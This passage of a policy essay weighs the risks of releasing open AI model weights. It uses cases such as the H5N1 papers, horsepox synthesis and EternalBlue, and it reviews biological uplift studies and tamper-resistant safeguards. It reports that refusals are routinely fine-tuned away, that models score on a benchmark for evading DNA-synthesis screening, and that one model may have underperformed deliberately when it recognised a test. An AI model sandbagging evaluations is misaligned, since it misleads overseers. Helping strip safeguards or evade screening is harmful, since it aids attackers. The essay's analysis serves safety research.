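In the autumn of 2011, two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to publish experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible among mammals. The natural virus rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily between them. The experiments suggested that this could change. Public health officials needed to know that, but the details might also help someone make the virus spread more easily on purpose.

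The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, recommended that the H5N1 researchers publish their general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work to do harm (National Institutes of Health, *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*, 20 December 2011). The advice wasn't binding. The board also worried that publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accident more likely, according to Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

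Three months later, after the researchers had revised their papers and presented new data, the board changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought that the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term and might improve the monitoring of flu viruses. They also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately, and that existing monitoring was too weak to benefit soon. On 19 April, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) announced that Collins and the health secretary agreed with the majority. The journals published both papers by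 the end of June.

Much of this dispute was factual. The majority concluded from Fouchier's manuscript that his altered viruses didn't appear to be both highly dangerous and transmissible through the air, while the minority concluded that they did. If 18 experts with classified briefings can disagree about what one paper enables, a developer's verdict on a model that can discuss all of biology deserves some caution.

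As part of the original compromise, the government had planned to give the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need for them, but DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, report that an "experts only" arrangement proved unviable. Export controls apply to American research that is not openly published, so scientists would have needed a licence even to discuss the details with foreign colleagues. This would have cut off health officials in the countries where the virus circulates. A developer that gives a model only to trusted defenders could face the same difficulty when many of the people who need it live abroad.

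No attacker is known to have used either paper in the 14 years since. The majority would have predicted this, but it's also compatible with the minority's view if nobody with the necessary skill has tried.

### Horsepox and the cancelled virus hunt

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially still hold the virus. In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues, who had synthesized horsepox, a related virus that is harmless to people. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier to re-create smallpox. The company Tonix partly funded the work because it hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine from horsepox. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for this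 vaccine weak and the business case weaker.

The publisher's committee on such research allowed the journal to publish the paper. *Synthetic viruses* (Thiel, 2018) quotes the committee's reason, which was that the study "did not provide new information specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus". Two of the scientists, Noyce and Evans (2018), likewise argue in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that talented people could already have learned what they needed from earlier publications. They say they obtained every institutional approval, told the World Health Organization (WHO) of their research interests and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper.

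Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, is much less satisfied with the process. Evans sat on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but the committee heard about the experiment only after he had finished it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later said it would have shared its own strain of horsepox, so nobody would have had to synthesize one.

Noyce and Evans also stress that the work takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. That makes misuse by amateurs seem less likely, but it weakens the claim that the paper gave nothing away, because an account of how one team managed such a difficult task is probably useful to the next team. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO committee, said that the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. DiEuliis and Gronvall are less critical, and say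 that the paper gives experienced virologists general guidance but not a recipe for smallpox. They add that the United States has enough vaccine for most of its population. Inglesby points out that a few countries hold most of the world's vaccine and that almost nobody is immune today. An outbreak might therefore be manageable in the United States but catastrophic in places with no stockpile.

Inglesby thinks journals are a poor last line of defence because an author rejected by several journals needs only one to accept the paper. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with editors in place of AI developers. He would prefer the review to happen before anyone funds or starts the experiment.

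The American aid agency USAID stopped DEEP VZN, a program to catalogue viruses that might someday spread to humans. The five-year, $125 million program, announced in October 2021, was meant to collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife, according to the Lewiston Tribune (2023). Supporters hoped it would help countries prepare for pandemics, and critics feared it would start one. Attackers could also use a public catalogue to choose viruses. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist, warns in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) that a single well-meaning scientist can release hazardous information that nobody can take back.

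Senator James Risch wrote to USAID on 16 May 2023 that the agency didn't have enough control over its partners, and that hunting for viruses wasn't a job for a development agency in any case (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2023). USAID ended its virus monitoring program that July. Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that it had allocated about 10 per cent of the money and had not begun field work.

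USAID, quoted by DT Next, explained that searching for unknown viruses was "not an Agency global health security priority at this time". It didn't say the knowledge was too dangerous to have, so the case is only partly an example of a government choosing ignorance for safety. Nobody can tell whether the samples that were never collected would have given warning of the next pandemic or caused it. But a cancelled project has no results to leak, and its managers never have to decide who may see them. The equivalent for AI would be for a company to decide, before training a model, whether its weights could be published. At that point the company has not yet spent the money on training and can still change what the model learns.

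### Encryption

For most of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Officials feared that criminals, terrorists and foreign governments would use it to hide from American surveillance. Banks, businesses and private individuals also wanted it to keep strangers from reading their messages.

The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. President Clinton's memorandum of 15 November 1996 moved commercial encryption products from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. It cited the growing legitimate use of encryption to protect privacy and data, and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export any encryption product to private users anywhere except embargoed countries,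 provided they submitted it for a technical review.

Foreigners could get encryption software without waiting for the United States to relax its export controls. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon left the country. Officially, such examples made no difference, because President Clinton's 1996 executive order set aside the usual provisions that let exporters argue that foreigners could already buy the same thing elsewhere.

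Encryption now protects online payments and the private messages of billions of people. Criminals use it too, and police forces regularly complain about it. The old restrictions also did damage. American companies had made deliberately weakened versions for export, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported them and that attackers could trick browsers into using them. Relaxing the controls looks right in hindsight, but encryption is an unusually easy case because it is itself a defence. At worst, officials feared a loss of intelligence, which can lead to deaths but is far less severe than the devastation Bostrom has in mind.

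### Software flaws and EternalBlue

A person who discovers a security flaw in someone else's software can keep quiet, tell the company or tell everybody. In the 1990s many companies ignored private reports, and some researchers published flaws immediately to force the companies to act. This warned users but also revealed the flaws to attackers before a fix existed. Most researchers now follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure, which gives the company a deadline to fix the flaw before the details are published. In October 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report. It wanted to balance the public's need to know with the companies' need for time to respond. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally allows 90 days.

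The US National Security Agency (NSA), by contrast, kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret. It built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit the flaw, and reportedly used it for spying for more than five years without telling Microsoft. The agency has never publicly explained this decision. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool. Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017, apparently after a warning from the NSA, and a month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. On 12 May the WannaCry attack used it to lock up more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The attack disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England.

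Keeping a secret for years is risky even if the risk in any one year is modest. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that an outsider steals the secret or discovers it independently. The chance of this happening within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

WannaCry, sometimes cited as a simple argument for openness, shows that even a powerful intelligence agency can lose its secrets. Private model weights could leak in the same way. But while the NSA kept the Windows flaw secret, every Windows user remained exposed to it, and Microsoft could have fixed it. A company that keeps its weights private doesn't leave computers exposed in this way, unless defenders needed that model to find the flaws. The attack also came two months after Microsoft released the fix, which many hospitals hadn't installed.

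### When publication helps defenders more

AI researchers often borrow the language of software disclosure. For example, OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe argue that conclusions from computer security don't automatically carry over to AI. They propose comparing how much a publication helps people who want to do harm with how much it helps those who want to prevent it.

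An attacker gains little from a publication if he would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by working it out himself or getting it from other attackers, or if he can't use it, for example because he lacks the equipment or skill. The same is true of defenders, but they also need people to work on a solution, an effective solution to be possible, and that solution to reach everyone who is exposed without costing too much.

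Publishing software flaws does well on these tests. Attackers can often find a flaw themselves, the software's maker can usually write a patch within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every affected building. Publishing nuclear research does worse still, since a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

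Applied to the historical cases, the framework gives roughly these answers:

| Case | Would attackers have had it anyway? | Could defenders act on it? | Did a fix exist and spread? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutron count, 1939 | Probably, after a delay | Mainly by starting their own bomb program | No |
| Bird flu papers | Only expert teams | Somewhat, by monitoring the virus | Vaccines, but slowly |
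| Horsepox paper | Experts, with effort | Very little | Vaccine, mostly in a few countries |
| DEEP VZN catalogue | Probably not | Perhaps, by preparing early | Not for unknown viruses |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes, by using it | It was the fix |
| Software flaws | Often | Yes | Usually, if people install it |

An informed person could dispute most of these judgments, especially about what attackers would have achieved alone. Still, in the cases where openness turned out well, the knowledge was easy to obtain and defenders could act on it quickly and cheaply.

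Publication most helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone". This zone was probably narrow for the bird flu papers, because most people who could have followed the methods could also have devised something similar. It is much wider for ready-made code that exploits a software flaw, since almost anyone can run it.

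The framework covers only deliberate misuse and its prevention. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that a publication that makes attacks somewhat more likely could still be worthwhile for its contribution to science or prosperity.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject an argument that many supporters of open models rely on. A researcher may say that her paper does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing, or because it adds only a little to what is already in print. They think she should leave this out of her decision and ask which rule she would want the whole field to follow. Kapoor and colleagues instead recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. Marginal risk is the better guide to what one release will change, but a rule for the whole field covers the case in which every developer justifies its own release by pointing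 to the others. Joliot-Curie's team published partly because it expected others to, and once it had, the others had little reason to wait.

### Where model weights fit

Weights resemble software flaws in some respects. They are easy to copy, and attackers may get an equivalent model within months anyway. If the dangerous capability is finding flaws in software, defenders can use the same model, and the flaws can be patched.

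A person who reports a software flaw tells the maker exactly what to repair, and after the repair the report is nearly useless to attackers. Published model weights don't identify any particular weakness, and attackers can keep using the model to look for new problems after defenders have dealt with the ones it already found.

In other ways, releasing weights is more like publishing the bird flu and horsepox papers. One willing publisher is enough to make the material public, nobody can reverse the decision, and the people in danger may live in countries that had no say in it. If the model's dangerous capability is in biology, defenders also face a long wait for a vaccine.

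Releasing weights could be more dangerous than publishing a paper when the attacker lacks skill. DiEuliis and Gronvall note that scientific papers leave out many details that experts take for granted, which limits who can misuse them. An attacker who gets stuck can keep asking a model for help, which he can't do with a paper. How far this help makes up for missing laboratory experience is an empirical question, and the answer determines how little skill an attacker can have and still fall in the Goldilocks zone. Shevlane and Dafoe expect weights to matter most to people who can't afford to train a model themselves. A wealthy government is mostly outside the zone because it can train its own.

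Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They wrote in 2020, when the obvious dangers were fake text and fake voices. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone to get money from his company, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Their reasoning applies less well to today's models that exploit software, because people can repair the flawed code. The same published model may therefore favor defenders in computer security but attackers in biology, and its developer can't release the weights for only one of these uses.

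### How much the outcomes can prove

None of the publications described here led to a catastrophe like the ones people feared, unless one counts the nuclear arms race. That is only weak evidence that the fears were exaggerated. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe from publishing a paper like the two on bird flu and the one on horsepox is equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, the chance that none of the three would cause a catastrophe is still 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. After seeing all three published without catastrophe, this person should raise the probability of "no risk" only from 50 to about 58 per cent.

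Successful secrecy is just as hard to recognize. If the American physicists had withheld the carbon result and German scientists had measured it correctly a month later, historians would call the secrecy pointless. It seems valuable only because captured German documents showed that the Germans had got the measurement wrong. When a journal turns down a paper and nothing happens, there is usually no such document, and the author may reasonably feel that the editors' concern was unfounded. Failures of secrecy are easier to find. EternalBlue is widely known, but a flaw that an agency keeps secret and never loses control of doesn't make the news.

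Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence that the risk of extinction was low, because any living historian would find a record of survival, however dangerous the past had been. This problem matters less for devastation as Bostrom defines it. If 15 per cent of humanity had died because of a publication, the survivors would know about it, so the absence of such an event is some evidence about the technologies people have had so far. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that nobody has had yet.

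There is often better evidence for the individual steps between a publication and its result than for the publication's overall effect. Investigators could count how many hospitals had installed Microsoft's fix when WannaCry arrived, and historians could identify the letters German physicists wrote after reading the French paper.

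## How much open models add to the risk of biological attack

Researchers can study the steps between a model's release and a biological attack before one happens. They can test what a model knows, give it to volunteers, and see how far the volunteers get on paper or in a laboratory. Biological risk is worth this effort because a contagious pathogen is the closest real candidate for a Type-1 vulnerability. A pathogen copies itself, so a small group that succeeded once could do damage far out of proportion to its resources.

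Some people already have much of the skill. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers could assemble an influenza virus. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and the same rate holds among researchers, the expected number of such people among the 30,000 is 0.03. For the expected number to reach one, a million people would need the skill, over thirty times as many.

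This sum is crude, and assembling an influenza virus is not the same as starting a pandemic. Gopal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the scientific literature did not yet describe a virus particularly likely to cause a new pandemic if released. Their one exception was smallpox, which is very hard to make. Still, the sum suggests that an open model would have to make a great many outsiders capable of an attack, or make the existing experts much more dangerous, to create the kind of vulnerability Bostrom describes.

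### The marginal-risk test in biology

The six steps that Kapoor and colleagues propose for judging an open model work like this in biology:

1. **Threat.** Name the attacker and the plan. A lone novice, a trained virologist and a state program need different kinds of help.
2. **Existing risk.** Ask what this attacker could do with textbooks, scientific papers and a search engine.
3. **Existing defences.** List what already stands in the way, such as controls on dangerous samples, checks on DNA orders, disease monitoring and vaccines.
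4. **Evidence of added risk.** Compare people who have the model with similar people who don't.
5. **New defences.** Ask whether society could cheaply cancel out the addition, for example by checking DNA orders more carefully.
6. **Assumptions.** State what the answer depends on, including how fast models will improve.

Most of the argument about biology is over the fourth step, because a fair comparison is expensive and making it realistic might be illegal. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework leaves out the benefits of a release, so finding some added risk isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

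Bengio and colleagues' warning that small increases can compound applies here too. Suppose a novice's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 with the internet alone, and developers agree to publish a model only if it raises that chance by no more than a fifth over the best open model already available. If each release uses the full allowance, the chance rises to 2.5 in 1,000 after five releases, 6.2 in 1,000 after ten, and 38 in 1,000 after twenty.

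Comparing each model with the internet alone would show how the risk has accumulated, but it would hold the eleventh developer responsible for ten earlier releases that nobody can undo. Blocking the eleventh release would still leave the chance of an attack at 6.2 in 1,000. A regulator therefore needs both comparisons, one to see what a release would change and the other to see how high the risk already is. It would also need much better measurements, since no published trial could reliably detect an increase of a fifth.

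### Studies of planning

Gopal and colleagues ran the best-known early study of an open model. They gave 17 people in the Boston area, from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, one to three hours to find out how to obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The researchers chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to it. The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, then the largest model with public weights. One version still had its refusals intact, while developers had trained the other not to refuse.

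The intact version almost always refused to help, while the altered one almost always tried. All but one participant found the altered version much more useful. No participant collected enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close.

The participants could also search the web, but no group used the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues therefore find that the study identifies a threat but doesn't establish the existing risk. Gopal and colleagues themselves say that papers and websites contain enough information to map out several routes to the virus. Their study is good evidence of what removing refusals does to a model, but it doesn't measure how much the altered model added to a search engine. Their warning about more capable future models is an extrapolation.

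In a 2024 red-team study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for RAND, an American research organization, people played the part of attackers. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the study found that access to language models did not significantly increase access to the information an attack would require, compared with access to the internet. An OpenAI study by Patwardhan and colleagues reached the same conclusion that year. Both studies dealt with information and planning, so neither tested whether anyone could carry out a plan.

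Bengio and colleagues caution that the early studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and went out of date quickly. They contrast these studies with a 2025 trial by Anthropic, in which models without the relevant safeguards substantially helped participants with tasks meant to stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, again compared with the internet alone. Models had improved by then, but the tasks and participants also differed, so the change in results doesn't measure that improvement.

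OpenAI studied a worst case before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 by retraining the model for harmful use, as a capable attacker might, and testing the result. The study did not test whether the model helped novices. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, a leading closed model, on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open models did about as well.

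Zhang writes that OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological capabilities, while Bengio and colleagues report that the retrained versions did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High". Both accounts can be true, because a model can be somewhat better than earlier open models and still fall short of a fixed threshold. A series of acceptable releases could approach the threshold in this way.

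### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the filters that normally block dangerous biology were switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, in which they worked alone and without human guidance on harmless tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

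The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only | P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The same, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

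On the main question, the internet group did better by one person. But the group with models did better on four of the trial's five tasks, and it had more members succeed at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps when the researchers compared the groups step by step.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. In this model, access to AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5 per cent. For the core sequence as a whole the estimate is 1.32, so the factor of 1.4 should not be compounded across tasks.

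The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners had trouble noticing the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by copying than by reading. Heavier users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from, and the researchers registered their main question in advance, so it would have been hard for a funder to bias the results.

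### What the null result leaves open

The trial is weak evidence that models give novices no help. Its designers expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

It's better evidence against a very large effect in the summer of 2025. In the earlier illustration, a million people are able to make a serious attempt, and the chance of at least one success in ten years is 10 per cent. Multiplying each attempt's chance of success by 1.4 raises this to 13 per cent, and multiplying it by 2.62 raises it to 23 per cent. Nobody knows whether the ratio for a laboratory task carries over to an attack. If it does, the increase is worth worrying about, but it is much smaller than the thirtyfold change that would bring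 the expected number of people in the residual who have the skill to one.

A novice working outside the study would also have a harder time than the participants did. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

Experts might gain more from the same models, because they know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer. They also start much closer to success. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models handle dangerous biology questions, reports that Anthropic judged that a later model, Opus 4.8, could plausibly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic didn't think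 the model had crossed its threshold for helping experts make new ones.

The trial is also weak evidence about teams. If five novices work independently and each has a 6.6 per cent chance of finishing, the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − 0.934⁵, or about 29 per cent. A real team could do better by dividing the work and correcting each other's mistakes, or worse if its members all trusted the same wrong answer. Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" involves five semi-skilled people working for a year, whereas each participant in the trial had at most 156 hours.

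Later models may be more useful to novices too, but no laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have been published. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares estimates across generations of models, finds that models help a great deal with information and substantially with design. Its estimates of help with the full process from idea to weapon are low and uncertain, and they haven't risen steadily. Opus 4.6 gave less of this help than expected, possibly because it recognized that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

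### Open models in 2026

The most detailed comparison of recent open models is in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the American company Reflection AI published in November 2026 alongside the weights of its model Beam. The company tested 13 open models, and all of them beat the reference score for human experts on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. The table shows the scores of Beam and Kimi K3 on four written tests.

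| Written test | Human expert reference | Kimi K3 | Beam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% |
| Virology laboratory methods | 21.1% | 50.5% | 52% |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 60% | 61% |

The results from 2025 suggest that these scores don't predict what a novice could do in a laboratory, which makes them less alarming. Hong's participants had little success with models that included OpenAI's o3, even though o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to Bengio and colleagues. A novice also has to think of good questions to ask the model, whereas a written test provides them.

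Most of the open models readily answered dangerous questions. On 398 high-risk requests from the BioTIER test, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 per cent, Beam 64.6 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 61.3 per cent. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9 per cent. The test doesn't measure whether the answers were correct, but many people who want to misuse an open model evidently don't need to remove its safeguards first.

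Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. An expert scored the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 per cent of the group's total.

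Reflection AI concludes from this that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because no group worked without a model. Ten people are also too few. If one novice in twenty could write a dangerous plan with a model's help, a group of ten would include no such person about 60 per cent of the time. For a Type-1 vulnerability, the person who scored 56 matters more than the many who scored zero. Nobody knows whether that score was due to the model, luck or unusual talent.

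Reflection AI has an interest in releasing its own model, though it openly reports most of the trial's weaknesses. Its choice of comparison is a more general problem. The company asked whether Beam was more dangerous than Kimi K3, which was already public, and rated Beam's added risk as limited. That is a reasonable answer about the risk added by one release. But if later developers also compare their models only with Beam or Kimi K3, none of them will measure how much risk open models as a group add compared with internet access alone.

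Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly judged that releasing an earlier open model was unlikely to add to the risk of a biological or chemical catastrophe.

Closed developers have been more cautious with models of similar ability. In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology and added safeguards as a precaution, because it lacked definitive evidence either way. By January 2026, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored nearly as well on Epoch AI's index of general ability. General ability isn't the same as ability in biology, but either OpenAI's precautions were unnecessary or the public can now download a model that warrants them. The absence of a known attack since then is consistent with both possibilities, because attempts are probably rare.

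### Misuse of a closed model

People misuse closed models as well. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had banned users of Claude over work that could support biological weapons, a case that CBS News reported. The case is evidence that some users will seek this kind of help from a closed service and that the company running the service can sometimes find them, though people in the debate often treat these two claims as rivals.

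Anthropic's disclosure is much weaker evidence about uplift. An account that asks suspicious questions may belong to someone planning an attack, a curious student or a researcher with a legitimate project, and a ban doesn't show how far the person would have got. The disclosure also doesn't show how many users Anthropic missed. Its monitoring could be a serious obstacle that catches nine in ten people planning attacks, or it could catch one in ten and leave most of them using the service.

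Comparing open and closed models by the number of known misuse cases would be misleading. When someone misuses an open model on his own computer, no company can report it. Known cases will therefore involve closed models more often, even if most misuse moves to open ones. Police might find an open model on a suspect's computer, but usually only after they had some other reason to search it.

### Materials, skill and checks on DNA orders

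Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think the need for equipment, regulated materials and practical skill is still a significant barrier for novices. Kapoor and colleagues likewise suggest that information might not be the main obstacle, and that measures later in the process could do more good.

A model can lower the skill barrier by answering questions about a failed experiment, sometimes from a photograph. In Hong's trial, 40 per cent of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, so they missed some of the help available. People more used to AI might get more from the models. Robots and commercial laboratories that work to order could eventually do some of the manual work, which would make a model's advice more useful.

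DNA-synthesis screening is a barrier that doesn't depend on controlling models, because it works the same way whether someone got his plan from Claude, Kimi K3 or a library. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders check whether the requested sequence resembles a known dangerous one, and they may also check who the customer is.

The weakest point of DNA order screening is its coverage, because an attacker can avoid it by finding one supplier that doesn't screen. Models may also learn to defeat the screening. Reflection AI gave 13 models a test from *ABC-Bench* (2026) that measures whether AI agents can get around screening tools while keeping the DNA recoverable. Kimi K3 scored highest, at 46.2 per cent, and Beam scored 27.9 per cent. The test covered only ten sequences, other AI models graded the answers, and nobody ordered any DNA, so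 these scores don't show that a real supplier would have been fooled. They do suggest that suppliers should test their screening against each new generation of open models.

*ABC-Bench* recommends that developers suppress this skill in all models and take special care with open weights, because nobody can recall them. It would let vetted researchers keep access to some other skills, such as designing DNA fragments, which have many legitimate uses. A developer could also leave dangerous material out of an open model's training data.

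The risk also depends on the AI tools that biologists use to design proteins and predict the properties of viruses. Most of these tools are open-weight. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards. Using these tools once required an expert, but language models can increasingly operate them for a user who describes what he wants in ordinary words. Studies that give volunteers only a chatbot don't measure the effect of combining the two.

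### Why defence is slow

Gopal and colleagues call biotechnology "offense-dominant" because a virus can spread much faster than a remedy, as Covid did. If an outbreak starts with 100 new cases a week and that number doubles every week, it reaches 1.6 million after 14 weeks and over 100 million after 20. People would slow the spread by staying at home, but even a vaccine that took only 14 weeks to design and test would arrive after the virus had reached many countries. Factories would then have to make billions of doses.

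Immunity is the one defence that can be in place before an attack. Gopal and colleagues estimate that the 1918 virus would have about a 95 per cent chance of failing to spread today, because its modern descendants still infect people and leave them partly immune. The viruses that a novice could copy from old papers are therefore often poor weapons. A virus that nobody is immune to would be far worse, but someone would first have to find or design it, which still takes an expert.

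The danger of an open model depends partly on what biologists publish after its release. If a laboratory described a new virus that spread easily between people, as critics feared the H5N1 papers might, a novice would not have to invent one. An open model that had seemed harmless for years could then help the novice follow the description, and its developer could not withdraw the copies already downloaded.

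## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

If a developer could publish a model without its dangerous abilities, most of the dispute over open weights would go away. Hospitals, students and small companies would get a capable model that was no use to someone planning a pandemic. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a leading model. Of the methods researchers have tried, keeping a model from learning dangerous knowledge has so far worked much better than training it to withhold that knowledge.

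### Refusing and not knowing

The filters around a closed model are separate programs, so anyone who runs released weights on a computer they control can leave the filters off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents tools for testing open models with and without their safeguards, concludes that there are few ways to defend such models and many ways to compromise them.

Refusal behavior is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too. A developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, which may include virology papers, and then trains it much more briefly to decline dangerous requests. This later training mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites research that describes it as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. A model trained not to share dangerous knowledge therefore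 still has it, unlike a model that never learned it.

People routinely remove refusals from open-weight models. The Centre for Future Generations points to thousands of models on Hugging Face that someone has altered to remove every guardrail, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Many of their makers presumably just dislike being refused, but anyone can download the altered models.

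Users can also weaken a safeguard by accident. For example, a model may refuse less often after a company retrains it on its own harmless documents. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 retrained versions of two models and found that their measured safety varied, often substantially, even with the random choices made during training. A single safety test is therefore a poor guide to how safe the next retrained version will be.

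### Training a model to resist retraining

Some researchers have tried to build refusals or gaps in knowledge that stay put when someone retrains the model. The best-known attempt is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 8 billion parameters and scrambled the way it processes dangerous topics. They then simulated attackers. In each round, they briefly retrained a copy of the model on dangerous material, measured how much knowledge came back, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. They did this 750 times. In simplified form, they were looking for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

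a × (average danger after an attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

The numbers *a* and *b* reflect how much the developer cares about each goal. The second term is necessary because replacing the weights with random noise would give perfect resistance but a useless model.

The measure of danger used in training also mattered. Training the model to make the attacker's errors as large as possible disrupted only the first few training steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. (In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights shift slightly.) Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about the dangerous text worked for the whole simulated attack.

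Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with 26 kinds of retraining, most of them 500 steps long. They used multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark, which covers knowledge close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The table compares their results for biology with those of an earlier method called RMU.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Biology questions before attack | Biology questions after attack (average) |
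| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

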